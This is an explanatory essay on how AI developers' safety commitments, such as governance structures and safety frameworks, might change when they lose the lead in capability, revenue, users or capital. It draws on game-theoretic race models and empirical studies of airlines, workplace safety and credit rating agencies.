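# How safety-focused governance commitments change when an organisation loses its leading position

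## What has been promised, and what counts as losing the lead?

Several artificial intelligence (AI) companies have publicly committed to putting safety ahead of profit or speed in certain circumstances. Some have unusual ownership arrangements that prevent investors alone from deciding what the company does. Many have published policies on how they will test new models for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find any. These commitments matter most at the frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day. For most of the 2020s these have been OpenAI, Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind) and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021.

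Such commitments have commercial drawbacks. Testing delays a release, safeguards annoy some customers, and a researcher who works on safety is not working on the next product. A company with a comfortable lead can accept these drawbacks more easily than one chasing a rival, so people often worry that a company will drop its commitments once it is overtaken. Losing the lead plausibly has this effect, but it might not. A company might keep its promises while behind, or weaken them while well ahead because nobody is in a position to object. Finding out requires knowing exactly what the company promised, and when and by what measure it fell behind.

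### Structures and promises about conduct

Some commitments are built into a company's structure, which determines who chooses its directors and what those directors must take into account. OpenAI is the best-known case of non-profit control. It began as a non-profit in 2015 and set up a profit-making subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, leaving the non-profit's board in charge. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. A body of trustees called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. Foundation ownership, in which a foundation with a stated purpose controls a business, is an older arrangement, common among large Danish companies such as the drug maker Novo Nordisk. OpenAI moved towards it in October 2025, when its non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation,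 with about 26 percent of a new public benefit corporation and the power to appoint that corporation's directors.

A governance structure, if it works at all, works by letting people who have less to gain from rushing decide whether to run a test or delay a release. It does not itself require either step, and how firmly these structures legally bind a company varies a good deal.

Promises about conduct are more specific. Companies make them mainly in safety frameworks, which are published policies on how they test for severe risks and what safeguards they then require. Anthropic (2023) issued the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish similar policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey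 by the AI evaluation group METR. All twelve policies describe safeguards for released models, and eleven describe how the company will prevent theft of its model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Only nine state conditions for holding back a release, and only eight for halting development.

Many frameworks contain if-then commitments: if a model reaches a stated capability, a stated safeguard will be in place or work will stop. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version that METR surveyed, has two capability levels that trigger such commitments. The company will not release a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model with "Critical" capability, meaning one that could create a new kind of severe threat, needs safeguards even during development. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in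 2026, it stated that the model met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

A company can also promise resources. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. A company can promise to publish test results, too. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for each later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

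A single document sometimes contains both governance structures and promises about conduct. In April 2026 Anthropic amended its Responsible Scaling Policy to let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. The amendment also entitled the trustees to regular briefings.

### Four measures of a lead

A lead means being ahead of rivals on a stated measure. Four measures recur in arguments about AI companies: model capability, revenue, number of users, and the capital a company can raise. Different companies often lead on different measures, as they did in the autumn of 2026.

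Capability is usually measured by an index that combines many tests into one score. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes one of the most widely quoted. Its November ranking, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra came first on several of the firm's individual tests, including one for carrying out scientific research tasks on a computer. It also beat Fable 5.2 by 1,318 to 1,271 at building interactive 3D scenes, which human graders judged, and by 79 to 75 on a trial robotics test. Nine days later, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, although they called it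 bad at software engineering.

So which model leads can depend on how an index weights its categories. In the version of its index introduced in October, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave a quarter of the score each to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Suppose model A scores 8 points higher than model B at coding, 6 points lower at science and the same on the other two. With equal weights, A leads by 0.25 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 = 0.5 points. If coding counts for 15 percent and science for 35 percent, A trails by 0.9 points with the same category scores.

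Scores also have error margins, which news reports tend to leave out. The research institute Epoch AI publishes a rival measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, ProPakistani reported that it had taken first place on that index with 161 points, one more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. A later Epoch AI table puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, by 161.3 to 161.0. The uncertainty range around each score is about eleven points wide, so the two models are best described as level. Scores from different versions of an index are not comparable. Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the Artificial Analysis index in June, as The Decoder reported, and 50 on a later version with harder tests.

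Revenue showed more clearly who was ahead. Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were $16.956 billion, up from $1.382 billion a year earlier, according to the securities filing summarised in Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026). That was more than its sales for the whole first half of the year, which were $16.3 billion (Kitson, 2026, *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue*). OpenAI ended November with about $50 billion in annualized revenue, roughly the same as two months before, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources as relayed by Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Annualized revenue projects a year's sales from recent subscriptions and usage, so it is less reliable than reported quarterly revenue. Even at face value, OpenAI's figure comes to $12.5 billion a quarter, well below Anthropic's.

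Landymore, like Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, linked the stall to the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model. That reception can explain only part of the stall, which began around the end of September, before GPT-6.2 came out in November. Still, a model can top a respected benchmark and disappoint its intended customers.

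The companies have long ranked differently by number of users. OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 800 million people a week in October 2025, and Google claimed 650 million a month for its Gemini app. Weekly and monthly counts aren't directly comparable, and companies choose which to report. A company that earns its money mainly from businesses, as Anthropic does, can lead on revenue with a fraction of a rival's audience. Caijing reported that at the end of September 2026 Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers each bringing in over $100,000 a year.

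Anthropic's rise was most abrupt when measured by capital. Its stock market listing in November, the largest ever by Landymore's account, raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, while OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round after lowering its target. Google is harder to judge by this measure because it can pay for AI out of its other businesses. Its third-quarter revenue was about $128 billion, most of it from advertising, so it may trail on an index for years without facing the pressure that a funding shortage puts on a smaller company.

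### Who led from 2012 to 2026

The modern field dates from 2012, when a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Google hired that group in 2013, bought DeepMind in 2014, and was the leading company in AI research for most of the decade. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI pulled ahead in publicly available language models with GPT-3 in 2020, but Google had strong models that it did not release, so it is arguable when OpenAI took the lead. ChatGPT gave OpenAI the lead in users from late 2022. GPT-4, released in March 2023, stayed on top of the Epoch index for roughly a year. According to Epoch AI, no model since has led for as long; the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Anthropic held first place for a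 time after releasing Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Google took it in November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro and lost it to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 within a month. Anthropic drew level in June 2026 with the release of Claude Fable 5. In September GPT-6 Astra put OpenAI ahead on the Epoch index, by 166 points to 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*), while Artificial Analysis (2026) had OpenAI and Anthropic tied. By late October they were tied on the Epoch index too, at 169 each, with Google three points back (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). In November Claude Fable 5.2 put Anthropic first on the Artificial Analysis index.

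### Shrinking leads, lost leads and companies that were always behind

A company with a shrinking lead is still first, but by a narrowing margin. OpenAI was in this position on capability in late 2023 and early 2024, as Google and Anthropic closed in on GPT-4. A company has lost its lead when a rival passes it on the measure in question, as Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed OpenAI's best model in November 2025. Some companies with published safety frameworks, including Cohere, Naver and G42, have never had the most capable model in the world.

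Confusing companies that lost a lead with companies that never had one produces bad inferences. If a company that has always trailed has a weak safety policy, losing a lead can't be the reason. Perhaps the company never wanted a strong policy, or could not afford one. To learn what losing a lead does, one has to compare the same company before and after the loss.

Anthropic's case complicates the usual story because the company was not in the lead when it published the first safety framework, about six months into the year that GPT-4 was the top model.

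Short leads also make it hard to tell whether a setback caused a policy change. Anthropic released version 2.2 of its framework in May 2025 and a complete rewrite, version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Between those releases, first place on the Epoch index went from OpenAI to Google and back. On the day of the rewrite, the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within one point of each other, a difference well within the margin of error. When positions change this fast, almost any policy revision will come soon after some setback that a critic could blame for it.

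Public rankings also lag behind what companies know. Google's partners had Gemini 4 Argon two weeks before the public did, and Google's own staff had it even earlier. A company's managers may therefore react to a rival's progress, or to their own, before it appears in any public ranking.

### Six things that can happen to a commitment

Take an invented company, Alder, which has promised to give outside testers four weeks with every new model before release.

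| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The company does what it promised, and the promise stands | A rival releases a better model, and Alder still gives the testers four weeks |
| Strengthened | The company promises more than before | Alder extends the period to six weeks |
| Weakened openly | The company promises less and announces the change | Alder says in a public post that two weeks will do from now on |
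| Weakened without notice | The company promises less and does not draw attention to it | Alder replaces "four weeks" with "adequate time" on its website and tells nobody |
| Breached | The promise stands, and the company acts against it | Alder releases a model after ten days of testing |
| Lapsed | The promise runs out or loses its object, and the company does not renew it | The promise covered models released before 2026, and Alder lets the date pass |

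The same terms apply to governance structures. A company weakens a commitment if it amends its charter to give trustees fewer seats, and breaches one if it ignores a vote of its trustees.

Changing a framework is not in itself a breach. All twelve policies in METR's survey provide for their own revision, and Anthropic had issued eight versions of its policy by May 2026. A single revision can strengthen one clause and weaken another, so it is better to judge each clause separately than the document as a whole.

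A single case can involve both a breach and an open weakening of a commitment. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of model evaluations three days after its policy's three-month deadline, and judged the added risk to be minimal. In the same announcement it extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing evaluations makes them worse. The delay was a tiny breach. The extension openly weakened that clause, even if Anthropic was right that it would improve the tests.

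## Why might falling behind weaken a safety commitment?

Game theorists have modelled how falling behind could make a company neglect safety. Their models make it easier to see what that argument assumes and where it fails. Most describe an idealised race towards one very powerful technology, so their numbers are not forecasts, but the models help show which way a change in the lead should push a company, and why.

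### A race in which safety costs speed

Much of the later work builds on a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, c, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.

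The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. No other team finishes, so only the winner's safety level matters. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning. The team values a rival's success as much as its own when e = 0, and considers it as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

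Now suppose that every team knows every other team's capability. Let Δ be the gap in capability between the best team and the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake only by setting its own safety below s − Δ. It would then win with a safety level of almost s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to it. Staying second is worth (1 − e) × s, because the leader succeeds with probability s and the runner-up values that success at 1 − e. The runner-up therefore stays put as long as

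s − Δ ≤ (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ ÷ e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race. It sets its safety level, s, to its lead divided by its enmity (Δ ÷ e), or chooses full safety if its lead is at least as large as its enmity.

With an enmity of 0.8, a lead of 0.4 allows the leader a safety level of 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. The runner-up's payoff would be 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 from overtaking and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 from staying second, so it gains nothing by reducing safety to overtake. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up would get 0.2 from overtaking and only 0.12 from staying second, so the leader would lose. When the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.1 ÷ 0.8 = 0.125. The chance of disaster rises from 50 percent to 87.5 percent, although the same team still wins.

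Extra competitors also raise the risk of disaster by shrinking the typical lead. In their model, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between zero and a maximum. If that maximum is 0.6 and enmity is 0.8, going from two teams to five cuts the average lead from 0.2 to 0.1 and raises the average disaster risk from 75 percent to 87.5 percent.

So the model supports the fairly specific claim that a leader will take fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. That fits a company in OpenAI's position in late 2023. The model is much less informative about a company that a rival has already passed, because in the model the most capable team always wins and a loser's precautions have no effect on the outcome. Each team also chooses only once, so no team can make a promise while leading and reconsider it after losing the lead.

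### What a team does once it is behind

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models the trailing side directly, though its racers are states rather than companies. Two states gradually learn about a risky technology, and in each period each state either deploys it or waits to understand it better. A laggard that is far behind, or that doesn't much mind its rival winning, waits unless it catches up. A capable laggard facing a bitter rival deploys before it understands the technology well. The paper compares this to the end of a footrace. Runners who are neck and neck have a fair chance of winning honestly, and a runner who is far back gives up. The runner most tempted to cheat is a little way behind and can win only by cheating. When a capable laggard faces a bitter rival, the shared risk falls if the laggard draws level.

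For decades, economists have studied how falling behind discourages firms, using models of patent races, where firms compete to make an invention first. In the main model in *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader makes more effort than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap closes. The same pattern appears in the two-stage race in *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987). In the model in *Dropout Behavior in R&D Races with Learning* (Lippman and McCardle, 1987), the follower drops out once the leader is far enough ahead. In an earlier model, in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival.

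None of these patent models includes the level of safety as a variable. They apply to safety only if the pressure to cut corners comes from trying to win, which is a plausible but additional assumption. A company that gives up on first place might keep its safety policy because it now gives up little by doing so. Or it might dismiss its safety researchers along with everyone else.

Laboratory tests of the patent models have had mixed results. Kassab and Xie, in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found that tied players made the most effort, then leaders, then followers, roughly as the theory predicts. Zizzo, in *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, found only limited support for the theory. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were slightly behind, and competition did not fade as the gap widened. When participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development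 in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) could choose an openly unsafe option, those who were behind were more inclined to choose it.

Leads since GPT-4's have been so short that probably none of the three main frontier developers has been far enough behind, for long enough, to count as a distant laggard. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and colleagues, 1983) explains why followers have good reason to stay in such a race. If research proceeds in several steps, or if firms see each other's progress only after a delay, a follower can jump ahead before the leader responds. Both conditions hold in AI. The discouragement effect probably matters more for smaller developers. Google, OpenAI or Anthropic after a bad quarter would seem closer to the dangerous case, in which a developer is slightly behind but can still win.

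### A disaster that harms everyone

A company that cuts corners may cause a disaster that ruins the company itself. In the Armstrong model, this risk is the only reason anyone takes precautions. It gives an overtaken company less reason to stay careful than one might expect, because its rivals' mistakes could also ruin it, and holding back doesn't remove that danger.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts the industry towards speed and makes disaster more likely. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to do it more harm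 than good. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Some AI companies' safety policies contain a milder version of this reasoning, known as marginal risk, which compares the danger from a company's own model with the danger that rivals' models already create.

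In the same model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but below the critical number of firms it also makes disaster less likely, because firms can afford more safety work as well as capability work. Falling behind on revenue or capital might therefore hurt safety, separately from any effect of falling behind on capability. This is only a suggestion, because the result concerns firms' resources in general, not those of one firm that has fallen behind.

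### When the leader waits for the follower

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked when two profit-seeking firms would do this without a government forcing them. In their model, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to advance its capability, at a speed between zero and one. Safety knowledge advances by itself at a constant speed g, also between zero and one. Danger depends only on how far the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a lower rate β as its rival's rises.

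The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a measure of how dangerous it would be for both firms to race from the point where capability and safety are level. If the hazard is below (1 − g) × (α − β), the firms race, and stable mutual restraint from a level start is impossible. If it is above (1 − g) × α, restraint is stable and all-out racing is not. Between the two cutoffs, either can happen. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard of 0.9 falls between them. Against a rival determined to race, a leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races straight away. If the rival would also slow down once it had caught up, the leader does better by showing restraint. A company with a given lead could therefore sensibly keep or drop its restraint, depending on what it expects its rival to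 do.

When restraint does hold, the leader slows or pauses while the follower goes at full speed until it catches up. The follower's haste adds no danger, because only the more advanced firm's capability creates risk. A company that is behind and moving quickly has therefore not necessarily become more dangerous. The leader will give up its lead only if safety knowledge isn't too far behind. If it would have to wait very long for that knowledge to catch up, it prefers to keep its lead and accept the risk.

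Secrecy makes this cooperation harder. Suppose each firm sees the other's progress only after six months, and a firm working safely advances at half its maximum speed. A firm that secretly switches to full speed gains the equivalent of three months' full-speed progress before its rival can react. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint survives only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, found something similar in a model where a firm that stops can never restart. When danger is high, each firm wants to stop only if the other does. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, or aren't confident enough that the other is rational, both may race until disaster.

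Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Fudenberg and Koh about information. With two teams, a maximum capability of 0.6 and an enmity of 0.8, disaster risk in their model is 62.5 percent if no team knows any team's capability and 75 percent if every team knows them all. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so discovering that a rival is close can only add pressure. Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose repeatedly, so each can reward the other's restraint or respond to a breach. Their model is more realistic for AI companies, which release models every few months and watch each other closely.

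### How large is each part of the pressure?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify the different reasons for racing. In its model, three equal companies each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research. Gan calculates how much the total risk (cumulative hazard) must fall before a company will accept one more month of delay. A reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough under a rule that binds all three companies, but a company in a race requires about 8.3 points. This larger figure has three parts.

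| Part of the threshold | Points per month of delay | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | 0.25 | Later profits are worth less than earlier ones |
| Hazard externality | 0.50 | Each company counts only a third of the risk that its own speed creates |
| Contest | 7.5 | Arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning the market from its rivals |

Gan assumed that racing companies put half of their computing power into capability research, then made the contest strong enough to produce that behaviour. This is partly why the contest looks overwhelming. The exercise does show that impatience and shared risk could not produce such a fast race on their own.

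The contest and the hazard externality contribute more evenly to the probability of catastrophe. The main scenario takes its 75 percent risk from a worked example by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and a common rule lowers that risk to about 6 percent. Removing the contest first achieves 91 percent of this reduction, but removing it after the hazard externality achieves only 39 percent, because each force strengthens the other. The average of the two orders is 65 percent. It drops to 44 percent when the starting risk is 25 percent, and the calibration fails when the starting risk is below about 11.8 percent. Surveys of AI researchers, as Gan notes, give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though these should be lower than a figure that assumes a full-speed race.

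Gan solves the model for companies that are level, so the results don't directly cover one that falls behind. But in the payoff formula with baseline values, the competitive gain from arriving a month earlier is greatest for a company level with both rivals. The gain is about 16 percent smaller for a company a year ahead of both or a year behind both. This agrees with the patent models, in which rivalry is fiercest when firms are close. It suggests that a company that loses its lead and falls far behind could be under slightly less pressure to hurry than one level with its rivals.

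One company's restraint achieves only part of what a common rule would. In Gan's model of three companies, if one slows to the coordinated pace, the others cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a single company's commitment. In their model, it leads rivals to slow down and can leave everybody better off, provided it is credible.

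### A cheap promise becomes an expensive one

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if its maker will predictably want to abandon it when it is time to carry it out. A leading company's safety promise can have this defect, as an example using the Armstrong model shows. Alder, the invented company from the previous section, now has a rival called Birch, and enmity is 0.8. Alder leads by 0.8 and promises full safety. The promise requires no sacrifice, since a company with that lead would choose full safety anyway. Birch then improves and passes Alder by 0.1.

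If Birch could be certain that Alder would keep its word, Birch could choose full safety too, because a fully safe Alder would be no threat. There would be no disaster, and Alder would get 0.2 from Birch's success. But once Birch has chosen full safety, Alder can win by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.9, which is worth almost 0.9 to it. Birch expects this, so it disregards the promise and lowers its safety level to 0.125, which makes disaster 87.5 percent likely and leaves Alder with 0.025. Both companies do worse than they would have if Alder could have made its promise binding.

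Armstrong and colleagues' model has no penalty for breaking promises, but one is easy to add. Suppose Alder loses an amount F, in the same units as the other payoffs, if it cuts corners. Overtaking Birch is then worth s − Δ − F, so Birch can maintain a safety level of (Δ + F) ÷ e. In this model, a penalty can therefore substitute for a lead. A penalty of 0.3 raises Birch's safety level from 0.125 to 0.5, the same level that a lead of 0.4 would give without a penalty. A penalty of 0.7 makes full safety possible.

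A rival, as well as a court, can penalise a firm for breaking a safety commitment. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, each firm holds back only while the other does, and both race permanently after any breach. That threat works when both firms are already holding back, but it does not deter a breach if the rival that has just overtaken the firm never held back, because that rival has no restraint to withdraw.

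Some promises are less vulnerable because they benefit whoever ends up behind. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) extended the Armstrong model with a pledge by every firm to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Losing matters less when the winner has to share, so the pledge lowers effective enmity. If firms pledge half the prize and regard the donations as 40 percent as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 0.8 becomes 0.5, and a lead of 0.1 supports a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.125. Bova and colleagues also found that firms would rarely want to back out after learning who was ahead. This is encouraging, but their test compares everyone pledging with nobody pledging. As they acknowledge, a winner that already has the money may still refuse to pay.

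Rivals and the public should give little weight to a promise made from a comfortable lead, unless breaking it would seriously harm the company. A promise from a company that is already behind can be better evidence of commitment, because it may require an immediate sacrifice. But this depends on when the duties begin. An if-then commitment about a capability that no model yet has requires little of any company that signs it, whether ahead or behind. The burden comes when a model reaches the threshold, as GPT-6 Astra did in cybersecurity, and by then the order of the companies may have changed several times.

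## Do people and firms take more risks when they fall behind?

Researchers can test the predictions of racing models against how people and firms behave. There are too few AI companies, and their precautions are too hard to measure, for a large statistical study, so the evidence comes from an online experiment about an imaginary AI race and from decades of data on airlines, factories, nuclear plants and credit rating agencies.

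Few of the industry studies follow a firm that lost a lead. Most look at firms that are short of money or struggling to meet a target, or at markets where competition has increased. A company can be in any of these situations without having been overtaken, and OpenAI overtook Google even though Google had plenty of money.

### An imaginary AI race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran the experiment described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Each participant played a company racing against one other. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately. It earned 2.4 units against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, while Safe earned 1 and 0.6 respectively. From the fifth round on, each round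 had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

The drawback of Unsafe was that a winner could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing those earnings. Losers never suffered setbacks, so choosing Unsafe was risky only for players who went on to win or tie.

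Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a person's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. Both predictions failed. Participants chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time at both risk levels, and 64 percent of the time in a group the researchers added later, where the maximum risk was 10 percent.

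The finding about falling behind came from an exploratory analysis that the researchers devised after seeing their predictions fail. It covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. In one full version of the analysis, each extra step ahead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent (p = 0.048). If position had no effect, chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about 5 percent of the time. The other full version left out each participant's first-round choice, and its estimated effect was slightly smaller, with a p-value of 0.113, well above the usual 0.05 threshold.

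The paper's title overstates its evidence. Both estimates describe only what players did after a round in which both players had chosen Safe. Such rounds were a minority, since participants chose Safe only about 42 percent of the time. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates lean the other way, with those further ahead slightly more inclined to choose it again.

The opponent's last move was a better predictor. The odds that a player who had chosen Safe would switch to Unsafe were over 80 percent higher when the opponent had just chosen Unsafe (p = 0.002). This link was significant in every version of the main analysis that included it, but the researchers caution that it may not be purely causal, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race. If companies behave similarly, an overtaken company's reaction may depend less on its position than on whether the rival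 that passed it is careful.

Winners chose Unsafe more often than losers, as the rules guarantee. Both players start level and each Unsafe choice adds an extra half step, so whoever chooses Unsafe more often wins. In a nine-round race, a player with six Unsafe choices finishes on 12 steps and a player with four finishes on 11. The losing player may still have made those four choices in an effort to catch up, so the result doesn't contradict the idea that falling behind encourages risk.

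The same arithmetic makes the effect of position hard to isolate. Cautious people tend to fall behind and then stay cautious, which can hide any temptation to take risks that being behind creates. This is probably why the effect looked stronger once the analysis controlled for first-round choices, which roughly indicate how cautious someone is.

A player in this game could fall behind only by being more careful than the opponent, whereas a real company can lose its lead because a rival has better ideas or more computing power. The participants also had not promised anyone that they would be safe, so the experiment tests whether people stay cautious after falling behind, but not whether they keep a commitment to safety.

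### Firms that are short of money

Large US airlines tended to have more accidents after less profitable years. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986, comparing each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs). Using the earlier year's margin helps to rule out the possibility that accidents caused the low profits. A margin 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents, equivalent to a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures at the accident rates of the early 1980s.

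This main estimate narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years. This comparison helps account for the possibility that some airlines may have managers who are better at both making money and preventing accidents.

The link was strongest for smaller airlines, and profits had no clear effect on accidents at the largest. Rose suggested that large airlines might find it easier to raise money, or that the aviation regulator might watch them more closely. Among small airlines, one extra percentage point of margin was also associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents, which are hazardous events that stop short of an accident. Among large airlines, higher profits were associated with more reported incidents. Incident reports are less reliable than accident records, though,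 because a conscientious airline may report more of its own mistakes.

In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) matched US government records of workplace injuries from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of the companies that owned the workplaces. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, injuries the following year were about 5.6 percent higher than average. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day were 6.5 percent higher.

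Something else, such as rapid growth or poor management, could cause both the debt and the injuries. So Cohn and Wardlaw also examined three events that changed some companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad, the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, and large swings in oil prices. The results implied that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would reduce a company's injury rate by roughly 8 to 12 percent. The three events affected largely different companies, so a single hidden cause is unlikely to explain all the results.

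The evidence isn't uniform. Cohn and Wardlaw found that the link between injuries and ordinary year-to-year cash flow disappeared when they compared each workplace with itself over time. They also cite an earlier, smaller study in which companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. But the newer *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) is consistent with their main result. When a company breaks the terms of a loan, its lenders gain power over how it is run, and the paper reports that the resulting pressure to cut costs harms workplace safety.

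Cohn and Wardlaw argue that this pattern occurs because safety spending is easy to cut, since its benefits come slowly and are hard to measure. The same is true of much AI safety research. These studies are therefore relevant to an AI company that loses its lead in revenue or capital and starts to run short of money, but they are little help in predicting what a rich company does when a rival builds a better model.

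### Markets where competition increases

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The borrower usually pays for the grade and prefers a high one, so an agency that keeps strict standards risks losing customers. Ratings are a useful comparison for voluntary safety standards because a company that adopts them can also lose business.

For decades, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the credit rating market. Then a third agency, Fitch, went from issuing fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in the typical industry in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, and Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used that variation to study how the two older agencies responded. Moody's and S&P's ratings were higher and less informative where Fitch had a larger share.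 Companies that S&P had graded as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it had graded as safe where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

Moody's and S&P remained the market leaders throughout, so this evidence concerns firms whose lead was shrinking. They were not short of money either, and Moody's revenue rose from $457 million in 1997 to $2.26 billion in 2007. If the finding is right, competition can weaken standards at firms that are still ahead and earning more.

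It may not be right, because Fitch might have expanded most in industries that differed in some other way that affected ratings. Becker and Milbourn checked several such explanations and rejected them. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after correcting for industry characteristics that the data do not record.

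In *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*, Vu, Alsakka and ap Gwilym (2021) found that S&P and Moody's gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after another agency, DBRS, did. DBRS appears to have been fairly lenient, so S&P and Moody's were not simply copying a lax competitor, which players in the race experiment tended to do.

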